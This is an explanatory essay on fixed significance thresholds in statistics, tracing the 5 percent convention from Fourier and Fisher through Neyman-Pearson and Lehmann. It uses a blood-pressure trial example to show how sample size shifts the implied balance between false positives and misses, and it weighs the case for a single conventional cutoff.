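# Fixed significance thresholds, sample size and the need for a utility function

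## Significance tests, sample size and the origin of the 5 percent convention

A significance test is a statistical procedure for judging whether chance alone could plausibly have produced a pattern in data. Researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and many other fields use these tests to decide which findings to report as real. The researcher usually assumes that there is no effect, calculates how probable data at least as extreme as those observed would then be, and calls the result "statistically significant" if that probability falls below a cutoff. In most fields the cutoff is 5 percent, regardless of the sample size or how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

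Critics of using one significance cutoff for every study argue that a cutoff makes sense only in light of the consequences of errors, so nobody can choose one well without a utility function, an explicit statement of how good or bad each outcome would be. Defenders answer that science needs a common standard that individual researchers cannot change to suit themselves. Much of the dispute is about how a test behaves as the sample grows, which a very simple test can show.

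### The parts of a test

Suppose a researcher gives a drug to *n* patients and records how far each patient's blood pressure falls, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The researcher wants to know whether the true mean change is zero. The individual changes vary around their mean with a standard deviation σ, which the researcher knows is 10 mmHg. In real studies, researchers usually have to estimate σ from the data, which matters in small samples but hardly at all in large ones.

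A significance test is an attempt to reject a claim called the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the mean is exactly zero. A null hypothesis that specifies one exact value is a point null. The sample average estimates the true mean, and its typical sampling error, the standard error, is σ/√n. With 100 patients, this is 10/√100 = 1 mmHg. Because of the square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many patients.

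The z-value is the estimate's distance from the null value, measured in standard errors. If the 100 patients show an average fall of 2.5 mmHg, z is 2.5. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is about 0.012 for a z-value of 2.5, counting departures in both directions. The same average fall in 25 patients would give a z-value of 1.25 and a p-value of about 0.21. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Misunderstandings of p-values are common, and *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (Ting, 2026) lists surveys that found them in Britain, Germany, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and Chile.

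The significance level, written α (alpha), is the cutoff below which a p-value counts as significant. At α = 5 percent, the p-value of 0.012 is significant and the p-value of 0.21 is not. When the null hypothesis is true, α is also the false-positive rate. If the drug does nothing and a thousand teams each run the trial at α = 5 percent, about fifty will get a significant result. A fixed threshold is a significance level that researchers keep the same whatever the sample size, subject or stakes.

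A test can also fail to detect an effect that exists. The miss rate, written β (beta), is the probability of that failure for a real effect of a stated size, and power is one minus the miss rate. Suppose the drug truly lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg. In trials of 100 patients, the estimates will scatter around 2 with a standard error of 1, and about 52 percent of them will be significant. The power is therefore 52 percent and the miss rate 48 percent. If the true effect is 1 mmHg, power drops to 17 percent. Because the miss rate depends on the effect size, any quoted miss rate assumes a particular effect size.

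None of these quantities measures the loss from a mistake. That requires a loss function, which gives the loss from each decision in each state of the world, or equivalently a utility function, which gives the value instead. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to buy a fertiliser that costs £1,000 a season and, if it works, raises the value of the crop by £5,000. Buying a useless fertiliser loses £1,000, and passing over one that works loses £4,000, the gain less the price. Correct decisions lose nothing. A 5 percent false-positive rate therefore costs the farmer £50 on average when the fertiliser is useless, and a 20 percent miss rate costs £800 on average when it works. A farmer facing other prices would want a different balance between the two errors, even with the same field data.

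### One cutoff at three sample sizes

The averages of large samples closely follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with 5 percent of its probability more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre, half on each side. A two-sided 5 percent test, which counts departures in either direction, therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the sample mean is further from zero than 1.96σ/√n. The cutoff is always 1.96 standard errors, but in the units that matter to a patient it gets much smaller as n grows.

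| Sample size | Standard error | Sample mean needed for significance | The same, in the blood-pressure example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1σ | 0.196σ | 1.96 mmHg |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.0196σ | 0.196 mmHg |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001σ | 0.00196σ | 0.0196 mmHg |

The false-positive rate is 5 percent in every row. In a trial of a million patients, though, an average fall of two hundredths of a millimetre is significant, even though it is too small to justify prescribing a drug. As Ting explains, the p-value measures how extreme an estimate is relative to the sampling variability expected under the null hypothesis, and a larger sample has less of that variability. Readers may take "significant" to mean "important", but the calculation does not support that reading.

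Researchers can turn the relation around and ask how many patients they need. Let δ (delta) be the effect they want to be able to detect, and suppose they want 80 percent power. Significance requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true mean is δ, the estimates scatter around δ, and 80 percent of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. To get the desired power, that point has to coincide with the cutoff, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. (The chance of a significant result in the wrong direction is negligible here.) Setting δ = 2.80σ/√n and solving for *n* gives the planning formula:

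n ≈ 7.85σ²/δ²

The formula gives about 196 patients for an effect of 2 mmHg, 785 for 1 mmHg and 78,500 for 0.1 mmHg. The constant depends on both error rates, rising to about 10.5 for 90 percent power at the 5 percent level and to about 11.7 for 80 percent power at the 1 percent level.

The formula contains σ, which is a fact about patients, and δ, the effect worth detecting, which somebody has to choose. Neyman (1957), who counted the design of experiments among the main uses of power, illustrated power with a trial in Calcutta of a chemical that women would take once a month as a contraceptive. Nobody expected it to work every time, but it was important to achieve "at least a substantial decrease" in the probability of conception. What counts as substantial depends on what the women and their doctors need the drug for. If the budget has already fixed the number of participants, as it often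 has, a researcher who keeps to the 5 percent level cannot choose the power for any given effect, because the sample size then determines it.

### How 5 percent became the usual level

The 5 percent figure predates the modern theory of significance testing. Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, reproduces a table that the French mathematician Joseph Fourier published in 1826 for the statistics bureau of Paris. For each of five probabilities, including 1 in 20, the table gives the distance from the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with that probability. Fourier measured distance in units of √2 standard deviations, so his entry of 1.38591 for 1 in 20 equals the modern 1.96 standard deviations. He did not treat 1 in 20 as a standard of proof, however. For practical certainty he required three of his units, or about 4.2 standard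 deviations, which chance alone would exceed about once in 45,000 trials.

Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist who worked at the Rothamsted agricultural station from 1919, made 5 percent the customary threshold. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) noted that a deviation has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 1.96 standard deviations, "or nearly 2", and that it was "convenient to take this point as a limit" in judging significance. He added that an older rule of thumb, three "probable errors", gave practically the same limit, since a probable error is about two thirds of a standard error. He gave convenience as his reason and did not derive the number from anything. The consequence he described for a false alarm was mild, in that a researcher using the rule would follow up a negative result about once in 22 trials.

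In the same passage Fisher remarked that small effects would still escape notice if the data were too few, and that "no lowering of the standard of significance would meet this difficulty". This is too strong if taken literally, but it is sound practical advice, because the main remedy for too few data is to collect more. In the trial of 100 patients with a true effect of 1 mmHg, relaxing the significance level from 5 to 10 percent raises the power from 17 to 26 percent, but it also doubles the false-positive rate and still leaves nearly three quarters of such effects undetected.

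In the next chapter of the book, Fisher also wrote that the same degree of variation may be significant in a large sample and insignificant in a small one. In his example, the association between the heights of fathers and sons becomes more significant as the sample grows, while the correlation settles towards a fixed value. He warned that his test did not measure the degree of association. The chapter recommends "a conventional line at .05", but Fisher graded his own conclusions. When he compared the hair colour of boys and girls among 3,883 Scottish children and found a p-value between .02 and .05, he called the difference "probably significant".

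Fisher's tables may have done more for the convention than his prose. Earlier tables listed the p-value for each value of a test statistic. Fisher could not reprint the standard table for the chi-squared test because of copyright, and he instead printed the value of the statistic at a few selected probabilities. In *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (1993), the statistician Erich Lehmann pointed out that a reader of such tables could see whether a result passed a given level but could not look up its exact p-value. Computers removed that limitation long ago.

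A year after the book, Fisher (1926) explained the idea to readers of the agriculture ministry's journal in *The arrangement of field experiments*. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) describes his example, an acre of land that received manure and yielded 10 percent more than a similar acre without it. Fisher wrote that if the difference had never reached 10 percent in twenty years of treating both acres alike, the evidence would have come to "the verge of significance". He then told readers who found one in twenty too weak that they might draw the line at one in fifty or one in a hundred, in a passage reprinted in *On the Verge of Significance* (Torbeck, 2010). Fisher himself preferred 5 percent and proposed to "ignore entirely all results which fail to reach that level".

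*On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) quotes an explanation for the lenient 5 percent level based on the consequences of each kind of error. Fisher was screening farming innovations. Other people would soon try to repeat a false positive and discard it when they failed, whereas a useful innovation that the screen missed might be lost. This account fits Rothamsted well, and if it is right, the 5 percent level began as a way to balance these two errors in a particular setting. It is a reconstruction, though, and in the passages above Fisher appeals to convenience and leaves the stricter levels open. He added in 1926 that a fact counts as experimentally established only when a properly designed experiment rarely fails to reach the chosen level. An experiment that rarely fails to detect an effect has high power, a concept that Fisher did not use and later resisted.

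### Two kinds of error

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman and the London statistician Egon Pearson denied that a test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They looked instead for a "rule of behaviour", under which a researcher computes some quantity from the data, rejects the hypothesis if that quantity exceeds a limit and accepts it otherwise. A researcher who follows such a rule cannot tell from it whether any single decision is right, but can know how often the decisions will be wrong in the long run. The error rate in their illustration was one in a hundred.

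A rule of this kind can fail by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between these risks to a problem posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how many votes a panel of judges should need to convict a prisoner. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger that released criminals pose to the community, and on current ethical views about punishment. Mathematics could show how to control and minimise the risks, they argued, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

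Their main mathematical result makes that division of labour exact. For a given false-positive rate, they asked which test has the lowest miss rate against a specific alternative. The answer is to reject the null hypothesis when the data are sufficiently more probable under the alternative than under the null. In the blood-pressure example, with a true mean of δ as the alternative, the logarithm of that ratio of probabilities is

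(nδ/σ²)(x̄ − δ/2)

where x̄ is the sample mean. For a positive δ the expression rises with x̄, so the best test rejects when the sample mean is large enough. The theorem settles which feature of the data to look at. How large is large enough depends on the false-positive rate, which the investigator has to bring to the problem. Neyman and Pearson recommended no standard value for it. Pearson did acknowledge a debt to Fisher here: according to Lehmann, he wrote to Neyman in 1978 that without Fisher's percentage tables the idea of controlling the false-positive rate would not have come to them so readily.

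Fisher was dismayed when Neyman and Pearson introduced an alternative hypothesis, as *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) recounts, and he accused them of mental confusion. One of his complaints was that nobody can calculate a miss rate from the null hypothesis alone, because the rate depends on how closely the rival hypotheses resemble the null. He was right about this, and power drops from 52 to 17 percent, for example, when the drug's effect shrinks from 2 mmHg to 1. Power is still useful, because a researcher can calculate it for the effect that would matter. Fisher's deeper objection was that scientists draw conclusions and do not make decisions of the kind a factory inspector makes.

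### What researchers do now

A typical paper mixes the two approaches. It tests a point null of no effect and reports the p-value as a measure of evidence, as Fisher would have, then labels the result "significant" or "not significant" at a level fixed in advance, as Neyman and Pearson would have. Ting cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who called this mixture the offspring of a "forced marriage" between incompatible theories. In her account, it spread because American universities grew very fast after the Second World War, and departments with uneven statistical expertise needed a procedure that people could follow without much judgment about each case.

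Combining the two theories need not be a mistake. Lehmann thought them largely complementary in practice and saw no difficulty in reporting a p-value, a verdict at a stated level and the power of the test together. But a researcher who applies the 5 percent level to every study, without asking how serious either error would be or what size of effect the sample can detect, follows neither Fisher nor Neyman and Pearson. Neyman and Pearson wanted the investigator to weigh both errors for the problem in question, and Fisher wrote in 1956 that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" which he applies from year to year and in all circumstances.

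## The case that a fixed threshold lets sample size set the balance of errors

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between false positives and misses to the investigator. Critics of fixed thresholds argue that an investigator who uses the 5 percent level for everything gives up that choice:

1. With a given amount of data and the best available test, a researcher can make false positives rarer only by making misses more common.
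2. The right compromise depends on what each error costs and on how probable each hypothesis was before the data came in.
3. At a fixed significance level, the sample size determines the miss rate for an effect of any given size.
4. Whoever picks the sample size therefore picks the compromise, and has no reason to expect the right one unless the costs and probabilities went into the choice.

Both sides accept the mathematics. Neyman wrote in 1957 that the significance level is "totally at the disposal of the experimenter", and that once the test and level are chosen, the miss rates are "perfectly determined". Aris Spanos, an econometrician who works in Neyman and Pearson's tradition, attributes the problem with very large samples to the same trade-off between the two kinds of error, although he thinks that lowering the threshold only reduces the problem. In *How to Choose the Level of Significance*,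 Kim (2015) gives his business students an example with an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. At the 5 percent level, the miss rate is 80 percent with 10 observations, 20 percent with 100 and 0.4 percent with 300.

A defender of fixed thresholds can deny that prior probabilities and the consequences of each error should decide the compromise between the two kinds of error. That claim is easy to accept for practical decisions, such as the farmer's about fertiliser. It is harder to accept for research whose results nobody will act on soon, and Fisher rejected it for such research.

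Neyman and Pearson agreed with the critics on this point. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, defined the "error of the first kind" as whichever error the researcher more wants to avoid, and said that this may depend on the researcher's "subjective attitudes". On that definition, researchers make a value judgment before they choose a level, when they decide which hypothesis to treat as the null. Pearson (1962), in *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, listed the significance level and the size an effect must have to matter among the things he and Neyman had left to personal judgment. In a passage that Neyman quotes, Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist who regarded all probabilities as degrees of belief, called it "quite untenable" to hold the level at 1 or 5 percent regardless of the miss rate.

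One worry about bringing in costs is that people disagree about them. *Type I II Errors*, a university teaching page, suggests choosing the sample size and the level together to minimise the total cost of errors and data, but acknowledges that two people might put different figures on the errors. However, a researcher who uses 5 percent without naming any figures still ends up with a particular balance of errors, and it is possible to calculate which costs would justify it.

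### The costs that a 5 percent cutoff implies

Suppose the blood-pressure drug either does nothing or lowers blood pressure by a mean of exactly 0.2σ (2 mmHg). The researcher runs a one-sided test, which counts only a fall in blood pressure as evidence against the null hypothesis. All of the 5 percent then lies on one side of the bell curve, so the cutoff is 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96.

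If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss is

(cost of a false positive × prior probability of the null × α) + (cost of a miss × prior probability of the alternative × β)

*Adaptative significance levels using optimal decision rules* (Pericchi and Pereira, 2016) traces the idea of weighting the two error probabilities this way to the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, and credits the statistician Morris DeGroot with explaining it clearly in a 1975 textbook.

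To find the rule with the smallest expected loss, take the possible results one at a time and ask whether the researcher should reject the null hypothesis on seeing them. Rejecting on a given result adds to the false-positive term in proportion to how probable that result is under the null. It also reduces the miss term in proportion to how probable the result is under the alternative. Rejecting therefore lowers the expected loss exactly when

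(probability of the data under the alternative) / (probability under the null) > k

where k is the weighted cost ratio, the cost of a false positive times the null's prior probability, divided by the cost of a miss times the alternative's prior probability. If k is 3, the researcher should reject only when the data are more than three times as probable under the alternative.

Let d be the size of the effect in standard errors, which here is 0.2√n. For a result with a z-value of z, the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities is dz − d²/2. (This is Neyman and Pearson's expression for the best test, rewritten in standard errors.) It rises with z, so the best rule is to reject above some cutoff, and the best cutoff is the z at which dz − d²/2 equals ln k. A cutoff of 1.645 is therefore optimal only if

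ln k = 1.645d − d²/2

The right-hand side contains nothing except the sample size and the effect, so every sample size has its own implied k.

| Sample size | d | Miss rate at the 5 percent level | Implied k | Implied costs, if both hypotheses were equally probable beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.74 | 3.1 | A false positive is 3 times as bad as a miss |
| 100 | 2 | 0.36 | 3.6 | A false positive is nearly 4 times as bad |
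| 400 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.24 | A miss is 4 times as bad as a false positive |
| 1,600 | 8 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | A miss is about 150 million times as bad |

The first two rows are reasonable. k stays between 3 and 3.9 for every sample from about 22 to 139 patients, so over that range the 5 percent level works much like a steady, moderate preference for avoiding false positives. This may partly explain why that level served well for so long. Kim cites the econometricians Hugo Keuzenkamp and Jan Magnus, who pointed out that Fisher meant his theory for small samples and did not discuss what level would suit large ones.

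With about 271 patients the implied k is 1. With more patients the preference reverses, so a researcher who uses the 5 percent level with 400 patients is acting as if misses were the worse error. With 1,600 patients, the level is optimal only for someone who thinks a miss is 150 million times as bad as a false positive, or for someone who considers the two errors equally bad but was already almost certain that the drug worked, and so would have had little reason to run the trial.

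At the optimum, a small reduction in the false-positive rate raises the miss rate by k times as much, so k also measures the trade-off between the two errors. With 100 patients, tightening the level from 5 to 4 percent raises the miss rate by about 4 percentage points, and a researcher could reasonably keep the 5 percent level to avoid that. With 1,600 patients, tightening it from 5 to 1 percent raises the miss rate only from about 0.1 to 7 per billion. Keeping the 5 percent level then means accepting five times as many false positives to avoid a negligible increase in misses. At this sample size, someone who weighted both errors equally would put the cutoff at 4 standard errors and make each error about 3 times in 100,000.

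With 1,600 patients, an average fall of 0.41 mmHg is just significant, so a researcher using the 5 percent level concludes that the drug works. But that fall is much closer to zero than to 2 mmHg, and it is 150 million times as probable if the drug does nothing as it is if the drug works. *Justify Your Alpha*, a primer for psychologists, gives two reasons for calling the default level suboptimal. A significant result can be more probable if there is no effect than if there is one, as in this example, and a different level can make the combined error rate smaller.

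The huge ratio in the last row depends on allowing only two possible effects. A real researcher who saw a fall of 0.41 mmHg would suspect a small effect rather than feel forced to choose between zero and 2 mmHg. Since only d enters the formula, 1,600 patients and an effect of 0.05σ give the same implied k, 3.6, as 100 patients and an effect of 0.2σ. A researcher can therefore defend the 5 percent level in the large trial by saying that a fall of 0.5 mmHg matters as much there as a fall of 2 mmHg did in the small one. That position is coherent, but it is a claim about what matters to patients, and most doctors would probably reject it. The form of the loss matters too. If the loss from an error grows in proportion to the size of the effect, for instance, a constant cutoff can be the best choice.

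### Lehmann's objection and his rule

Lehmann (1958), in *Significance Level and Power*, complained that the textbook procedure controls false positives but leaves the miss rate "to the mercy of the experiment". He said that the suggestion to take power into account was not new, but he added an argument that the usual defence of a fixed level undermines itself.

According to that defence, a false positive is a more important error than a miss, so researchers should hold its probability fixed and accept whatever miss rate results. Lehmann replied that in a large enough sample, the miss rate becomes much smaller than the fixed false-positive rate. The researcher then guards far more closely against the error that is supposed to matter less. In the example, with 400 patients, false positives are already about five times as common as misses.

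A low error rate does not by itself prove that a researcher is giving that error too much weight, because the error may just be easy to avoid. But Lehmann's comparison is correct here because the estimates have the same spread under both hypotheses. The two error rates are therefore equal exactly when k is 1, and misses are the rarer error exactly when k is below 1.

Lehmann pictured the choice on a graph with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical. For any sample size, the best tests form a curve that bows towards the corner where both rates are zero, and more data move the curve closer to that corner. A fixed significance level is a vertical line on this graph, and the researcher accepts whatever miss rate the curve has where it crosses the line. Ideally the researcher would draw indifference curves, each joining pairs of error rates that are equally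 acceptable, and choose the test that reaches the best one. Lehmann thought this too complicated for most applications. He proposed instead fixing the ratio of the miss rate to the significance level, for example at 9. Under that rule, a researcher would use the 5 percent level only when the miss rate there is 45 percent, and the 1 percent level only when it is 9 percent.

Applied to the blood-pressure trial, the rule gives these results:

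| Sample size | Significance level | Miss rate | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 percent | 67 percent | 2.6 |
| 100 | 4.3 percent | 39 percent | 4.2 |
| 400 | 0.7 percent | 6.2 percent | 6.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.001 percent | 0.009 percent | 8.0 |

The implied k still varies, but only by a factor of about three, and false positives carry more weight than false negatives throughout. With 100 patients, the rule is almost the same as the convention.

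Someone still has to choose the multiple. Lehmann noted that 9 would be the minimax choice, which minimises the worst-case expected loss, if the loss from a false positive were nine times the loss from a miss. He did not base his proposal on this, or think the proposal logically compelling. He wrote that no rule could be both convincing and suitable for every occasion "except the Bayes solution", which minimises the expected loss but requires enough knowledge of the losses and prior probabilities. Without that knowledge, he considered a rule of thumb acceptable. He described existing practice as a rule of thumb too, since researchers already chose between 5 and 1 percent according to how seriously they took a false positive.

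### Economists, websites and small samples

Economists made the same complaint early on. Ziliak and McCloskey (2004), in *Significance redux*, credit Kenneth Arrow with dismissing mechanical significance tests in 1959. They thought this took courage, because Arrow's teacher, Harold Hotelling, had been one of Fisher's ablest followers. They argue that the choice of significance level, relative to the alternative hypotheses, is "a scientific and social decision" that depends on the loss function.

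In a later book quoted by Kim, Ziliak and McCloskey wrote that without a loss function "a test of statistical significance is meaningless". The argument from sample size does not support so strong a claim. The derivation shows that the 5 percent level is a poor choice for most purposes in the larger trial, but the false-positive rate is still 5 percent at every sample size, and a reader can rely on that without knowing anyone's loss function.

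In *Against NHST*, an online summary of criticisms of null hypothesis significance testing, the writer gwern says researchers use a threshold of 0.05 out of "historical accident & custom", when they should use a loss function to set it according to how bad a false positive would be. In the discussion below the essay, a reader asks how to compare two versions of a website after timing 30 people on each. Gwern answers that 0.01 may be too loose for a site that earns millions of dollars, while 0.10 may be fine for a personal one.

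The derivation suggests that this advice is incomplete, because misses also have a cost. On a site with a thousand times the revenue, a false positive and a miss might each cost about a thousand times as much, which would leave k and the best cutoff for 30 people per version unchanged. The more valuable site has a reason to test many more people, and a stricter cutoff would make sense with so much more data. Gwern's figures would be right without extra data if false positives were disproportionately expensive on the large site, for example because changing its design takes months of engineering.

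Critics who write about small samples often favor a higher significance level. Kim cites the psychologist B. J. Winer, who wrote in 1962 that levels of 0.3 and 0.2 may be more appropriate when power is low and the two errors are about equally important. The blood-pressure example supports his suggestion. With 25 patients and a k of 1, the best cutoff is half a standard error, which makes both error rates 31 percent.

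Ziliak came across such a case in the late 1980s, when he worked for Indiana's department of employment. The state did not publish unemployment rates for black urban teenagers because the samples were too small for the figures to reach conventional significance levels. He argued to the head of his division that this kept the problem out of public discussion. A false alarm would have done fairly little harm to a government deciding whether to look into youth unemployment.

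However, Winer's condition that the errors be about equally important is essential. Suppose k is 10, because false positives are especially harmful or because most drugs of this type fail. The best level is then about 0.3 percent with 25 patients, 1.6 percent with 100 and 0.5 percent with 400. A sceptical researcher with very little data should be stricter than one with a moderate amount, because weak data cannot outweigh good reasons for doubt. So there is no single correct adjustment for small samples, just as there is no single correct level.

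### Planning for 80 percent power

Defenders of the convention can reply that careful researchers control the miss rate as well as the false positive rate. They decide which effect they want to detect and recruit enough people for 80 percent power.

This reply is better than critics tend to admit. In a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, 80 percent power requires d to be 2.49, which means 155 patients for an effect of 0.2σ (or 196 in a two-sided test). Putting 2.49 into the formula gives a k of 2.7, whatever effect the researcher is planning for. Researchers who always plan this way weigh the two errors consistently across studies, at least for the effect they had in mind.

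They have still made two value judgments. One is the ratio of the miss rate to the false-positive rate, 20 percent to 5 percent, which implies a judgment about the relative costs of the two errors. The cost ratio need not equal the 4-to-1 ratio of error rates. For someone who minimises expected loss with even prior odds, the choice is justified if a false positive costs 2.7 times as much as a miss. For someone who follows the minimax rule, the figure is 4. The same 155 patients could instead give a 20 percent false-positive rate and a 5 percent miss rate, which would be the better choice if k were 0.37.

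The statistician Richard Royall asked in 1997 why nobody ever proposes a trial of that second kind, in a passage that Alexander Etz (2014) reproduces on his blog. Royall agreed that a false positive is sometimes much worse than a miss, as when the new treatment is far more expensive than the old one or causes more discomfort. But the planned error rates stay the same even when a miss is worse.

Royall also described how planners arrive at 80 percent power. They first ask for 5 percent on both errors and find that the required sample is too large. They try a miss rate of 10 percent, find the sample still too large, and settle for 20 percent. In the blood-pressure trial, those steps would take them from 271 patients to 215 and then to 155. If Royall's description is accurate, the 80 percent figure reflects the research budget more than anyone's view of the harm a miss would do. In his view,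 planners never relax the false-positive rate because they also read a small α as a sign of strong evidence, whereas they see a high miss rate as bad luck. Etz replies that in Neyman and Pearson's framework it is equally legitimate to adjust either rate, as long as the researcher does so before the experiment and according to the relative harm of the two errors.

Choosing which effect to detect involves the other value judgment, and it greatly changes both the sample size and the chance of a miss. A planner who wants 80 percent power against an effect of 0.4σ needs only 39 patients, and will miss a true effect of 0.2σ about 65 percent of the time. One who wants the same power against 0.1σ needs 619 patients, and will miss an effect of 0.2σ about once in 2,300 trials. Both can truthfully report 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. If a fall of 2 mmHg is what matters to patients, the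 second planner's trial has an implied k of 0.015, so the 5 percent level is right for it only if a miss is about 66 times as bad as a false positive. With a power calculation, the planner chooses the effect worth detecting instead of choosing the sample size directly. This is an improvement, because doctors and patients can argue sensibly about how large a fall in blood pressure matters.

Many researchers never make that calculation, and those who analyse existing records usually cannot choose their sample size. *On the Choice of Risk Levels in Managerial Decision-Making*, an article in *Management Science*, observed that analysts generally set the false-positive rate at 5 percent and almost ignore the miss rate. In *Size Matters*, Ziliak and McCloskey (2004) checked every full-length article in the *American Economic Review* that used regression analysis, 182 from the 1980s and 137 from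 the 1990s. Only 4.4 percent of the articles from the 1980s and 8 percent of those from the 1990s considered the power of their tests. The share with samples so large that size alone could produce statistical significance rose from about 14 to 32 percent.

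## The case for one conventional threshold

Defenders of a common threshold can accept that the 5 percent level implies very different cost ratios at different sample sizes, but they deny that each researcher should therefore produce a utility function. Some argue that a scientist's job is to draw conclusions, and that whoever acts on a conclusion should weigh the costs of doing so. Another argument is that readers need a standard that authors cannot adjust. A third, more practical argument is that costs and prior probabilities are harder to state honestly than an error rate.

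### Conclusions and decisions

The best-known attack on reading tests as decisions is Fisher's (1955) *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*. He objected to treating significance tests as an "acceptance procedure" that leads to decisions in the sense of Abraham Wald, who analysed statistical methods as rules for choosing between actions. Fisher thought that phrases such as "errors of the second kind" had misled mathematicians "without personal contact with the Natural Sciences". Neyman (1956) replied in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* that no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible without alternative hypotheses and both error probabilities. He added that the idea of a cost function for faulty judgments seemed to go back to Laplace.

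The statistician John Tukey drew the distinction more carefully in a talk he published in 1960. According to *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022), Tukey took a decision to mean acting for the present as if something were so. People can do that on very little evidence, and can even act on two incompatible assumptions at once, as when someone books a holiday and also buys life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises". They reach it without considering its consequences, and other researchers then build on it. Because conclusions are meant to last, Tukey wanted them to have low error rates.

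This distinction gives a reason to keep any one user's losses out of the test. A finding that a drug lowers blood pressure may interest a doctor, a manufacturer and a physiologist, who would lose different things if it were wrong. But the distinction does not determine how low the error rates should be. When researchers build on each other's conclusions, a false one wastes their work and a missed one deprives them of something useful, so errors still have consequences, spread over more people. Fisher, who rejected the view of tests as decisions, also denied that scientists keep to one fixed significance level.

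Conclusions are also hard to separate from decisions in practice. Lakens points out that researchers often have to decide whether an effect is worth building on before it is firmly established. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We’re Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the two categories clear as descriptions but not distinct enough to guide the choice of method.

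Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, doubted that accepting a hypothesis could mean taking it for granted regardless of the stakes. Buses ran from the end of his road to London Airport every few minutes and took an hour. He normally took this for granted, because he only used the buses to go shopping, but when he had to get a friend to a plane, he allowed at least an extra hour. A defender of Tukey could fairly answer that Smith's beliefs about the buses stayed the same and only his actions changed. That answer supports reporting how strong the evidence is, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a single cutoff.

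### Tests as measures of evidence

The American statistician Allan Birnbaum tried to keep Neyman and Pearson's mathematics without treating a test result as a decision about how to act. In *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (1977), he contrasted a lamp manufacturer, who tests a sample of lamps and decides to withhold the batch, with a geneticist, who tests whether two genes lie on the same chromosome and decides that the evidence favours this. Birnbaum called this second reading of a test "evidential" and thought it described most scientific practice. Pearson told him in 1974 that his own outlook in the 1920s and 1930s had been evidential too.

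On this reading, the strength of the evidence from a test result depends on both error rates. Birnbaum regarded a rejection as strong evidence if the test had a false-positive rate of 6 percent and a miss rate of 8 percent, and as very strong evidence if the rates were 1 and 20 percent. If both were 50 percent, he considered the result worthless, because a coin toss has the same error rates.

Birnbaum also argued that expected loss cannot capture what such a researcher wants. A test written as (10, 0) has a 10 percent false-positive rate and no misses. In some genetic studies he would be indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10) but would prefer (5, 5) to both, because it guarantees fairly strong evidence whichever way the result goes. Someone who minimises the expected loss from errors cannot have these preferences, because indifference between (10, 0) and (0, 10) means that the two errors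 have equal weight, which gives (5, 5) the same expected loss as the other two.

The example shows that a loss function counting only wrong verdicts leaves out something researchers value. However, Birnbaum said he would reverse the preference, "with certain scientific goals in view", if the rest of the chromosome map already rested on conclusive evidence. He was still choosing a test by its usefulness for a purpose. He also conceded that nothing in his approach selects among best tests with error rates of (1, 5), (2, 2) and (5, 1), although anyone using such a test has to choose one.

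The philosopher Deborah Mayo instead uses error rates to judge how severely a claim has been tested. In her view, data are good evidence for a claim only if it has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have turned out worse for the claim if it were false. Suppose a trial of 100 patients finds a just-significant average fall in blood pressure of 1.96 mmHg. If the true mean fall were only 1 mmHg, 83 percent of such trials would show a smaller fall than this one did. The claim that the true fall exceeds 1 mmHg therefore passes with a severity of 83 percent. A trial of 10,000 patients with a just-significant fall of 0.196 mmHg has the same p-value, but the severity for the same claim is practically zero. Mayo (2017) makes the general point in *Why significance testers should reject the argument to “redefine statistical significance”* that a given significance level indicates a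 smaller discrepancy from the null as the sample grows.

Severity guards well against misreading large samples, and calculating it does not require a utility function. But it does not support a fixed threshold, and Mayo suggests that good practice might "shirk all cut-offs". She would have researchers report the p-value they obtained, show that they can reproduce the effect, check their assumptions and account for any selective reporting. Readers would still have to judge whether 83 percent is severe enough and whether 1 mmHg matters.

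### A standard that authors cannot bend

Tukey's reason for wanting conclusions was sociological. Science is decentralised, and scientists can no longer meet in one room to agree on what to do, as the early Royal Society more or less could, so they send each other conclusions instead. Tukey thought that without conclusions they would have to "rearrange and replan the entire fabric of science". Smith, who considered significance tests a poor theory of inference, granted that a practising statistician has to convince other people as well as herself, and that this may affect her choice of method.

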